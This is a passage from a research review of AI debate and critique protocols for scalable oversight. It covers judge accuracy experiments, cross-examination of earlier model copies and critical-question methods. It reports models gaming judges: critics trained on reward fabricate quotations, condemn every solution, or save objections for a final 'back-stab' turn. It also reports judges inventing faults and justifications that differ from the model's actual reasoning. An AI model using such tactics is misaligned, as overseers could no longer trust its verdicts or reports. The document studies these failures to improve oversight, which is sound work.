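| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 16.0% to 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 18.3% to 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 27.7% to 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 13.5% to 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 13.3% to 14.9% |

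The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the changes in the last two are not. The samples were large enough that a gain of more than three to five points in those two rows would probably have shown up.

False acceptance fell by more than the last column suggests when measured as a share of wrong solutions only. About a quarter of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, and its judge accepted roughly 60% of these after consultancy and a third after debate. For the Opus pair, the share fell from about 70% to 47%. Wrongful rejections changed by less than three percentage points as a share of all verdicts in each of the three successful pairs, so the judges had not simply become harsher.

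### When the judge can use a challenge

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairs by two conditions. The first is the critic's advantage over the judge in telling right solutions from wrong ones. To measure it, they scored both the critic's decisions to agree or disagree and the verdicts of a judge who saw only the solution. The critic had the higher macro-F1 in the three successful pairs, but it scored slightly below the judge in the gpt-oss pair and only 0.7 points above in the smaller Qwen pair. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them did not predict the result, because this was true of every debater, including the two whose criticism brought no gain.

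The judge also has to check the challenge rather than simply accept it. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the transcripts and record whether the judge had checked for itself, for instance by tracing the code or deriving the puzzle's rule. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done so.

| Debater and judge | Consultancy | Full debate | Critic's opening only |
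|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The two judges who gained nothing checked less when a critic was present. In one case, a program printed 4 for the input 0, where the correct output was 1. The gpt-oss critic named this input but misreported the program's output as 0. The judge then wrote a table in which the program treats 0 as a special case and prints 1. The code contains no such case, but the judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

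No human reviewer checked the ratings behind the table, although careless rating is unlikely to explain a drop from 82% to 16%. A bigger problem is that both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the five pairs can't show which condition matters more or whether both just reflect weaker models. In every pair, the critic and judge also came from the same model family, so they may have shared blind spots.

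Where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's own, so a judge who copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well. The high rates of checking suggest that these judges did more than copy, but the experiment doesn't separate the value of the critic's opinion from the value of its evidence. A future experiment could do so by showing some judges only "agree" or "disagree" and others the failing input as well. So far, the result supports giving a judge a capable second model that may raise challenges, but not a rule about what form those challenges should take.

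### A larger judge, another prompt and a second consultant

Elasky and colleagues repeated the judging for the larger Qwen pair with a judge as strong as the debaters and with a simpler prompt. The scores are macro-F1.

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
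| Qwen3.5-122B | simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

Debate scores stayed about the same each time, while consultancy scores rose toward them. A judge that does better alone gains less from the critic, and in the last row the gain is no longer significant. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate for the original judge, because the first prompt had limited its performance in consultancy.

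That prompt told the judge to trace an example, to treat the author's defence as biased, and to reject a program only on a concrete failing input. Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions after seeing judges invent failing inputs. In one debate, both debaters correctly called a program sound, but the judge rejected it, claiming that one line would overwrite the last item of a list. The line above prevents this. A rule that demands evidence for a fault can therefore lead a model to make the evidence up. But the instructions helped the gpt-oss judge. Its scores fell by 2.4 to 6.9 points without them, partly because it began to return badly formatted verdicts.

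In the test with two independent consultants, the second consultant raised macro-F1 from 0.695 to 0.717 in the larger Qwen pair, a gain that could be due to chance, and lowered it from 0.694 to 0.638 in the smaller pair.

### What rebuttals add

Elasky and colleagues also tested the judge with only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairs, 94% to 99% of these verdicts matched those given after a full debate. In the smaller Qwen pair, the rebuttals changed 132 of 988 verdicts, 104 of them towards acceptance, but did not make the judge more accurate.

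One apparent reason in the transcripts is that the critics did not back down after rebuttals that should have exposed their false challenges. One critic claimed that a row in a puzzle solution contained colour 7, which never occurs in the examples. The proposer quoted the row, which had a 6 in that place, and the critic repeated its claim. Another critic skipped a line when tracing a program and so calculated the wrong output. When the proposer pointed to the missing line, the critic restated the same trace.

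Rebuttals may still be useful in training. Kenton and colleagues (2026) weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, letting the solver reply to the critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer and raised the share of correct solutions almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, rebuttals showed no benefit in preliminary runs. Arcadia Alignment found that a rebuttal round helped on programming problems and puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs.

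### Invented faults

Since at least 2022, critiques written by models have helped people find flaws in summaries and in model-written code, but some of the flaws they reported did not exist. Elasky and colleagues trace this work back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) and *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024). Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models are better critics, but that their own answers are harder to criticise.

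How often critics invent faults depends on the task. Elasky and colleagues published counts that can be used to calculate the share of wrong solutions that the critic challenged and the critic's precision, which is the share of its challenges that were aimed at a wrong solution.

| Critic | Task | Wrong solutions challenged | Precision of challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 78% | 97% |
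| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 49% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 73% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 47% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 63% | 67% |

All five critics missed more faults than they invented, but a third of the smallest critic's challenges were against correct programs. Elasky and colleagues think false challenges are more common in code than in puzzles because a faulty trace looks plausible to a judge who can't run the program. In a puzzle, a false rule soon conflicts with the worked examples.

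Even these figures overstate how well the critics did, because they measure only whether the critic was right to disagree. The gpt-oss critic that named the input 0 counts as correct although it misreported what the program printed. A stricter measure would count a critic as correct only if the fault it stated was the real one.

The answer key can be wrong too. Elasky and colleagues reviewed BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, and found at least one defect in the wording or tests of 646. One task asked for a series of dates that includes both the first and the last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. A critic can correctly predict that a program returning ten dates will fail this test, even though the program does what the task asked. Developers who train critics on such tasks reward them for finding mistakes in the tests.

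### Training critics to win

In the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge voted eight times on each solution, and the critic's reward was the share of votes that rejected it. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. A critic trained with a prompt that called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions ended up just as adversarial as one told to attack.

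The critic learned to make different criticisms depending on what the judge would believe. With the normal judge, it pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, but these quibbles seldom won a majority of the votes. With the weakened judge, it fabricated quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, using bold type and capitals for emphasis.

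Kenton and colleagues then tested whether the critic lacked the ability to find faults. They held the solver fixed and trained critics with the true answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions learned to classify them well. A critic rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too erratic or changed too little from its first impression. The critic's main difficulty seems to have been persuading the judge of a fault rather than finding it.

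Invented criticism did more damage in an experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026, *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*). They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. Even as the judge's verdicts got worse, the solver kept improving and did better than one trained without a critic, though the published curves come from a single random seed. Kenton and colleagues, whose judge held up much better, used harder problems and limited critics to 150 words, and either difference may have helped.

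Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating 50 programs for each question and 50 critiques of each program, then favouring those that persuaded the judge. Without a critic, favouring persuasive programs led to more wrong ones. Adding an unselected critique prevented this, and picking the most damaging critiques instead made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic does need training, because a fixed critic did no better than no critic in their preliminary runs. The Arcadia experiment used only 28 questions and a weaker form of optimisation than training, so it could have missed a benefit from stronger critics.

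Arcadia Alignment also noticed that its critics, which had no private space for reasoning, often listed several supposed flaws before they reached a real one. By then the judge had stopped trusting the critic. This supports limiting each challenge to one fault and giving the critic time to think first. Kenton and colleagues asked for a single decisive error in their prompts, but did not compare this with asking for a longer list.

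Papers on models that revise their own answers use other rewards. *MADA-RL* (2026) trains a critic on its reward minus twice the average accuracy of the models that answered first, so the critic gains most by being right where they were wrong. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reports that training raised critique quality from 3.171 to 3.738, as scored by a model for correctness and for pointing to concrete steps. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) trains the model that receives the criticism, rewarding it for resisting a misleading critique or using a helpful one to correct a mistake. In all three, success depends on the models' own answers, so the results don't show that a weaker judge would find the criticism easier to assess.

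### Winning without refuting

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, asked whether training debaters to win makes debate more useful to the judge. They used the hidden-story format, with a version of Llama 3 8B as both debaters and a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo as judge. They rewarded each speech according to the judge's expected final confidence in the speaker's answer. Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training consultants in the same way made them more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

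The improvement seems to have come from better evidence rather than better challenges. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Arnesen and colleagues measured the effect of refutation by comparing debate with three versions of consultancy.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposed consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
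| Two opposed consultants, read together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

The last two rows differ in format only in whether debaters can answer each other, and the gain is just two points. Single-round debates, in which nobody can reply, also gave the same accuracy as two-round debates. In the transcripts, debaters regularly challenged each other for misreading a quotation, but Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that these challenges affected the verdict.

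A second consultant helped the judge much more here than in the programming experiments, because it could quote from a story the judge could not see. When the judge can see the whole program, a second consultant only adds another defence, and the judge still needs someone to look for the fault. Challenges are therefore likely to be most useful where the judge already has the evidence but finds it hard to check.

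### Objections held back until the end

A critic who speaks last has a reason to save its best objection until nobody can answer it. Wells and colleagues saw something close to this in the longer version of their debate, in which the critic spoke twice and had the final word. In what they call a "back-stab" strategy, the critic learned to agree at first that the solution appeared correct, which left the solver nothing to rebut, and then to attack it in the last turn. These attacks were mainly emphatic condemnation, so the critic was hiding its disagreement more than any strong argument, but a critic with a strong argument would have the same incentive to wait.

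*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) proposes borrowing a rule against this from American policy debate, where speakers present their arguments in long opening speeches and may not introduce new ones in the shorter rebuttals. The side defending the proposition also speaks last. In a comment on the proposal, Ethan Elasky suggests requiring each side to set out its whole case at the start and allowing later arguments only if they answer a new development. This exception would avoid the problem Prakken identified, where a strict rule shuts out an argument that nobody could have made earlier.

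In theory, requiring full disclosure limits which problems a debate can settle. Elasky points out that the strongest results about debate depend on exploring a tree of arguments too large to write out. If each side has to state everything at once, the judge can settle only problems whose complete solution fits into a text the judge can check, a class known as MA. The rule also requires the judge to recognise whether a late point is new or a restatement, which a weak judge may not be able to do.

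Other rules change who can answer. Wells and colleagues suggest simultaneous final statements, so that neither side can tailor its last turn to the other's. Elasky notes that both sides could still save their arguments for that turn. He also mentions an older idea from Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, which lets a debater give up part of its reward in exchange for another round, so that it can answer a false objection made at the last moment.

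The proposal and its comments report no experiments on these rules, and Wells and colleagues had not tried their suggestion when they published. Two other results are relevant. In the openings-only format of Elasky and colleagues, the critic has no late turn, and the judge did as well as after a full debate. But these critics had not been trained through repeated rewards, so they had little reason to discover the trick. Kenton and colleagues did train their critics, and in one version they gave the solver the last word after a single critique. That helped the weakened judge, although the solver also used its last word to write in capitals and make accusations.

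A cost for failed challenges would act on invented faults as well as late ones. Suppose a critic receives 1 if the judge rejects the solution, loses c if it challenges and the judge accepts the solution, and gets 0 for agreeing. If p is its chance of persuading the judge, a challenge pays on average when

p > c / (1 + c).

If there is no penalty for a failed challenge, any chance of success makes a challenge worthwhile. With a penalty of c = 1, the chance has to exceed one half, and with c = 3, three quarters. Kenton and colleagues' reward had no such penalty, because a critic whose challenge failed earned at least as much as one who agreed with a solution that the judge accepted. Elasky and colleagues warned the critic in its prompts that it would lose if it disputed a solution that the judge accepted, but they never removed this warning for comparison, so its effect is unknown.

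Because p measures whether a criticism persuades the judge, not whether it is true, a critic facing a gullible judge can invent a fault, win the verdict and avoid the penalty. Wells and colleagues propose a large penalty when the solver can show that a criticism is spurious, but the judge would still have to recognise that the solver is right. When the answer is a program, a developer could avoid this problem by requiring the critic to supply an input that makes the program fail, then running the program on that input.

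## Queries: cross-examination and questions from the judge

Only a definite claim can be challenged, and a dishonest debater can avoid making one. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, when they had people play the debaters (*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, 2020). Two people who understood a physics question argued before a judge who didn't. One defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one by whatever means worked. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky puzzles. One puzzle is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts.

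The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with very able judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each case. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or changed the subject. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if an iceberg's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and demanded an explanation of something else.

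Barnes and colleagues then made the debaters choose one disputed claim, argue only about that, choose a disputed part of it, and so on. This kept them on topic but exposed a harder problem. Arguments were limited to 250 characters, which was too short to define terms precisely, so the dishonest debater could wait for an objection before deciding what a word had meant.

### One word with two meanings

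One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

The first half of the argument, that the iceberg's displacement increases, is true only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone. On that reading the water needn't spill over, because the air no longer takes up any room. The second half, that an increase would make the water spill over, is true only if "the iceberg" includes the air, and then the displacement doesn't increase. When the honest debater attacked the first half, the dishonest debater could say that the word meant the ice alone, and when the honest debater attacked the second, that it included the air. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats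 to a modest one when challenged.

The honest debater can point out the switch, but then the judge has to keep both readings in mind and see why neither is enough. In practice this didn't work reliably. A rule against ambiguity wouldn't help either, because honest debaters also have to use short, ambiguous phrases.

### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's remedy, cross-examination, is a query to a version of the opponent that has not seen the later debate. It works in four steps:

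1. A debater picks an earlier statement by the opponent and writes a question about it, up to 200 characters long.
2. A copy of the opponent, taken just after the opponent wrote that statement, answers in up to 200 characters.
3. The debater may repeat the question, for instance ten times.
4. The debater may enter one question and its answer into the record in place of an argument. The judge doesn't have to read the rest.

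With a language model, making the copy only requires deleting the later messages from the model's context. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a version in which a debater can at any point erase its opponent's memory of the current context and ask it to commit to whether a statement is true or false.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rule with prime numbers. There are eight primes up to 20, but the dishonest debater claims there are nine. When challenged, the debater claims that five of them are no greater than 10, though there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To reach five, the debater splits the range and says that two primes lie "between 5 and 10", which leaves three for the numbers up to 5. The honest debater then asks a copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5.

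| Copy's answer | Primes in the upper part | What the honest debater attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 is included | 5 and 7 | The addition, which counts 5 twice |
| 5 is not included | 7 | The claim that there are two |

In the published example, the copy says that 5 is not included, and the judge only has to see that the range contains one prime instead of two. The iceberg argument fails in the same way. If the copy says that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from that meaning to the water spilling. If the copy says it includes the air, the honest debater points out that the air escapes instead of sinking.

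A copy can also refuse to choose. The honest debater can then rephrase the question and, if that fails, show the judge the refusal. Barnes and colleagues argue that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on that claim later. This works much like a commitment store, except that the opponent enforces it by quoting the answer.

### Why the copies have to agree

Barnes explained to Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP that the copy can't tell which meaning will be convenient. If it settles on one, the opponent can attack whichever part of the argument that meaning makes false. If it answers at random, repeated questions will expose a contradiction. Copies that choose each meaning half the time have a 99.8% chance of giving both answers within ten tries. Prakken's prosecutor had to hide the point of his questions from the witness, but a debater questioning a copy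 doesn't need to, because the copy has no way of seeing it.

Barnes first wanted the debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but the list would have been impossibly long because an opponent can take the argument in many directions. Christiano mentioned the difficulty to Chelsea Voss, who suggested questioning a version of the debater that doesn't know what came later in the debate. This holds the debater to a complete position without requiring them to write it out.

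The rule can also catch an honest but careless debater. Suppose an honest model misreads a question one time in ten. In ten tries, it has a 65% chance of giving at least one wrong answer, and under the 2019 rules the opponent may show the judge that answer alone. Showing all ten answers would be fairer but would take more of the judge's time.

People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes for copying that work with human debaters. In the first, a debater surprised by an answer can return to the original statement, have the opponent fix its meaning, and replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back indefinitely. The second uses teams of two, and one member of each team leaves the room. If a debater suspects the opponent of adjusting an answer, the opponent's absent partner sees the record only up to the original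 statement and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then guesses which answer came from the opponent's partner, and a correct guess wins the debate. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this second version. A reader commented that a debater with less than an even chance of winning should demand the test at once, since a blind guess is right half the time.

Training is also difficult because a dishonest model would have to be unpredictable to its opponent yet agree with its own copies, when the opponent is another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to two teams of identical players playing rock-paper-scissors, where teammates must choose the same move without a secret signal. They think the game has no equilibrium, so training might never converge. They also report that cross-examination "seems to help in practice", but give no accuracy figures.

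### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle a larger class of problems. With perfect play, the original debate game can settle problems in PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues state that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

Suppose a dishonest debater misreports the result of a very long computation. The honest debater can look for the error by halving, as in the prime-counting game. The dishonest debater states what the computer's memory contained at the start, middle and end, and the honest debater picks the half that contains the error. This works as long as the contents fit into the transcript. If they don't, the dishonest debater can describe the midpoint only vaguely, and an enormous number of exact states may fit the description. Some of them could follow from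 the start and others could lead to the stated end, even if no single state does both. The description is then ambiguous in the same way as "the iceberg", with too many possible meanings to sort out by ordinary questions.

With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater, taken from the start of the debate, for one bit of the memory at one step. The copy has no record of the later debate, so its answer can't depend on which half of the computation is in dispute. Its most likely answers to all such questions form a complete account of the computation, which nobody has to write down. Because the reported result is wrong, the account must contain an error. By repeatedly halving the computation, the honest debater can find a single faulty step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater changes one of those bits to hide the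 error, the copies' answers will contradict the change.

This works only if the honest debater knows how the copies would answer. Barnes and colleagues therefore assume that the debaters are copies of one model and that each knows everything the other knows. Barnes told Filan that the debaters would also share internal activations. Two copies that worked separately, each on its own side of the case, might know different things.

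The result also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes acknowledged in the interview that real models can't solve arbitrary problems in NEXP, and that a dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw neither side can find.

### One faulty step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved results for honest debaters with limited computing power. They consider a computation of T steps, some of which call for a human judgment, such as whether a study has a serious flaw. They call a request for one such judgment an oracle query, which is unrelated to the queries that debaters put to each other. Their protocol with cross-examination has three steps:

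1. Alice writes out the result of every step of the computation.
2. Bob names one step that he considers wrong, together with the earlier results it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those results and redoes that step, asking for a human judgment if the step needs one. Alice wins if the step is right.

The proof has two cases. If Alice's final answer is correct, she can write out the true computation, and any step Bob names will pass the judge's check. If her answer is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from the results it depends on. Bob can find that step by running the computation himself, and the judge will reject it. The honest debater never has to do much more work than the computation requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

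Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol without cross-examination. Alice states the contents of the memory at the midpoint of the computation, Bob picks a half, and they repeat these steps on that half. In the table, S is the amount of memory the computation uses and l is the length of one oracle query. The entries omit constant factors.

| | Without cross-examination | With cross-examination |
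|---|---|---|
| Each debater's work | T log T | T log T |
| Judge's time | S log T | l log T |
| Oracle queries by the judge | a fixed number | a fixed number |

For a million-step computation that uses a million bits of memory and thousand-bit oracle queries, the judge's work falls from about 20 million units to about 20,000. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the computation in either protocol.

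Brown-Cohen and colleagues define cross-examination more broadly than Barnes and colleagues do. Their definition lets the debaters and the judge question independent copies, and the judge read only selected parts of the transcript. The three-step protocol needs only the selective reading. In that protocol, nobody asks what a statement means, and Bob challenges the argument by naming the faulty step. The theorem therefore supports precise challenges to a fully written argument more directly than it supports queries.

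A second protocol does use independent copies of the debaters. It is for human judgments that vary from person to person. In the example given, a review of research on caffeine and learning, Alice must decide whether to exclude a study as flawed. She states the probability that a human rater would call it flawed, say three quarters. The protocol then uses a random number to treat the study as flawed with that probability. To stop either side from rigging the random number, the protocol combines one number from a copy of each debater, and the result is random as long as one of the two is. If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge asks a sample of raters. Alice loses if the share who call the study flawed is too far from three quarters.

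The honest side wins this version with a probability of at least three fifths, and repeating the debate raises that probability. The number of ratings required depends on K, which measures how strongly small shifts in individual judgments can affect the final answer. For a fixed K, this number doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it can be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 would require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Those constants are there to make the proof work, and a practical version would have to use far fewer ratings.

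Both protocols cover only arguments that a person with enough patience could check in full. They also depend on the debaters predicting human judgments accurately. If raters tend to get a certain kind of step wrong, the protocols will reproduce their mistake.

### What experiments with models show

No experiment published through 2026 appears to have added cross-examination of earlier copies to a debate between models and measured how much more often the judge is right. The case for it rests on the theory and on what Barnes and colleagues observed in their human debates.

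The closest evidence comes from fact-checking. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri et al., 2023), one language model made a factual claim and a second questioned the first over several turns, looking for answers that conflicted with the claim. On four benchmarks, this detected false claims better than existing methods, often by a large margin. The method relies on a false claim being likely to conflict with other things the model says, so a model that holds a false belief and answers consistently with it would probably pass. The experiment also had no opposing debater and no weaker judge to persuade.

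A direct test would compare two groups of judges. In one group's debates, the opponent would answer questions with access to everything said so far. In the other's, copies of the opponent without the later context would answer the same questions. If the models, number of questions and amount of text were the same, a difference in accuracy would come from the missing context. Some of the questions should involve ambiguous terms, since the rule is meant to address ambiguity.

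### Questions from the judge

In the interactive debates defined by Khan and colleagues, the judge can also question either debater, ask for clarification, or point to a part of the problem. Letting judges ask questions has mostly brought no clear gain. The physics judges of 2019 could question the debaters and still didn't choose reliably. In the consultancy format of Carro and colleagues, the judge questions a single model between its statements, but people's accuracy went from 51.25% before the consultancy to 48.75% after. The study didn't test consultancy without questions, so the questions may have helped a little, but not enough to make up for the absence of an opponent.

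Judges are badly placed to ask good questions because they don't know where the mistake is. Barnes gave Filan the example of someone listening to two physicists who each say that the other has made an error. The listener can only guess which error to ask about, but the physicists know. Barnes would therefore let the debaters choose what to examine, and deduct a small part of the final score for each choice. An honest debater regains the lost points on reaching the opponent's real mistake, while a dishonest debater whose opponent has made no mistake keeps losing points.

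A model's replies can also influence what a judge asks next. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* deals with this in conversations between a person and a single model. A guarantee about how often the person will accept a wrong answer therefore has to hold after every possible course of the conversation.

Some questions help a judge more than others. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) collected advice from regular feedback sessions during a study in which human judges questioned debaters and consultants about stories that the judges couldn't read. Asking for the text around a quotation was useful, because it can reveal that the quotation is misleading. Asking a dishonest consultant for evidence for the other answer worked less well, because the consultant could say there was none. Judges were also advised not to trust a debater just for being responsive.

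The AI debaters of the time were easier to catch when they defended a wrong answer. Asking them to summarize the whole story could bring out the right answer, and asking about the other answer often led them to reveal that theirs was wrong. Training models to win debates would strongly discourage these admissions. Asking for the text around a quotation should remain useful as long as software checks the quotations, since the judge then doesn't depend on the debater's honesty.

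Questions also take up turns. Elasky and colleagues found that turns after the critic's opening added little when the judge could see the whole solution.

### Questions that come with the argument

A judge who doesn't know what to ask could use a prepared list of questions. In *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno catalogued about sixty common patterns of argument, such as reasoning from an analogy, from consequences or from an expert's opinion. Each scheme consists of typical premises, a conclusion, and critical questions about where such an argument tends to fail. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a format for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, calls these questions "pre-packaged cross-examination" and scores an argument partly by the share of applicable questions it answers.

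*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) illustrates the expert-opinion scheme with the argument that you don't need sunscreen today because Dr. Smith says it isn't necessary in May. The table sorts some of the paper's questions by the part of the argument that a bad answer would undermine.

| Critical question | What a bad answer damages |
|---|---|
| Is Dr. Smith an expert in skin care? | The premise that Smith knows the subject |
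| What were Dr. Smith's literal words? | The premise that Smith said this |
| Might Dr. Smith be biased? | The step from Smith's opinion to the conclusion |
| Do other experts agree? Does the claim fit the known evidence about the sun in May? | The conclusion itself |

In Prakken's game, the questions about expertise and wording would be challenges to a premise. The question about bias prepares an undercutting counterargument, and the questions about other experts and evidence prepare a rebutting one. A protocol could require a debater who cites an expert to answer all these questions, so a weak judge wouldn't have to think of them.

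Someone still has to fit the questions to the argument, and models have been unreliable at this. Calvo Figueras and Agerri collected 220 real texts, including contributions to American election debates and an online consultation about airline rules. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled almost 5,000 questions about them, some based on the schemes and others written by a model. The labellers judged 61% useful, meaning the answer could undermine an argument in the text. Another 23% were valid but unlikely to challenge anything, and 16% were invalid, for instance because they could apply to any text or introduced something the text never mentioned.

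Calvo Figueras and Agerri then had eleven models write three questions per text for 34 of the harder texts. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged about 57% useful questions. About half the questions from two Qwen models followed the same two templates, one of which asked what evidence the speaker had for a claim. That question is good only if the claim is a weak point. All eleven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

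The models were even worse at recognising useful questions. Without human-labelled examples for comparison, their agreement with people was at most 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement. The human annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.54, so the task is hard for people too. This matters for a protocol that rewards good queries, because a weak judge would have to tell them from idle ones.

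Drawing on different sources and selecting among the results can improve the questions. Calvo Figueras and Agerri found in *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) that questions derived from the schemes and questions written freely by a model tend to target different aspects of an argument, so a longer list could combine them. The winning entry in a competition on the task, described in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), used one model to write questions and another, in the role of a strict and sceptical judge, to pick the best three.

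None of this work measures whether the questions lead anyone to the right answer. Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024) come closer in *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*. They report that models' reasoning on logic and mathematics problems improved when the models checked it against a set of critical questions. But the questions helped the answering model, and the study had no weaker judge who had to decide whether to believe that model.

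### How models answer critical questions

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested how well models defend an argument under such questions. Nine models each gave a verdict on 200 moral dilemmas and justified it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scheme behind each justification and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the case. After the tested model answered them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored the defence on whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient. The reasoning the model produced before its verdict went through the same procedure where it was available.

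Most defences held up. The scorers found a failure on at least one criterion in 18.2% of cases, ranging from 1.0% for GPT-5.4 to 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The failing answers were relevant to the question but gave too little support for the conclusion. The models contradicted themselves or abandoned their argument in only 2.1% of cases. More often, they weakened a claim when a question challenged it. Defences with poor support were not longer than the others, but they used words such as "might" and "could" more often, about 13 times per thousand words compared with 9.

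If debaters react the same way, cross-examination will produce fewer open contradictions than the prime-number example suggests, and more answers that are hard to pin down. The models in this study could see the argument they were defending when they answered, so the result doesn't show what copies without the later context would do. The dilemmas also had no answer key, so the scores measure how well a model defends its verdict, not whether the verdict is right.

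A debater can also influence which questions it faces, because the questions depend on the scheme it uses in public. In every model whose reasoning Henselmans and colleagues could examine, the justification used a different scheme from the earlier reasoning in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. The models most often reasoned from values, but the share of arguments from consequences rose from about 8% in their reasoning to about 16% in their justifications to a reader. A judge who draws questions from the public justification may therefore be testing an argument that the model didn't use to reach its verdict.

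## Concessions and retractions: letting a debater change its mind

A good question can show a debater that its answer is wrong, but standard debate doesn't let the debater concede. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that they were "not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement". The ban ensures that the judge hears a case for each answer until the end. It also makes one side keep defending a false answer, and it leaves the judge to settle disputes that the debaters could have settled themselves.

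A debater that changes sides makes two moves at once, retracting its own answer and conceding the opponent's. This leaves the judge little to decide if the debater has a good reason to switch. But a debater that switches for a bad reason removes the only objection to a wrong answer, and the judge then sees two capable models in agreement.

### A protocol that allows switching

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues borrow from human mediation, where a mediator helps the parties find the point on which their disagreement turns, called the crux. Their protocol, Disagreement Resolution, works as follows:

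1. Two models answer a hard multiple-choice question separately.
2. Each model reads the other's answer and reasoning and lists every concrete conflict between them. For each conflict, it states whether its own argument or the other's is stronger, or whether neither convinces.
3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning in four to six steps, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
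4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, for at most five turns.
5. The judge reads the final positions, with a note on whether the models agree. It may reject an agreed answer.

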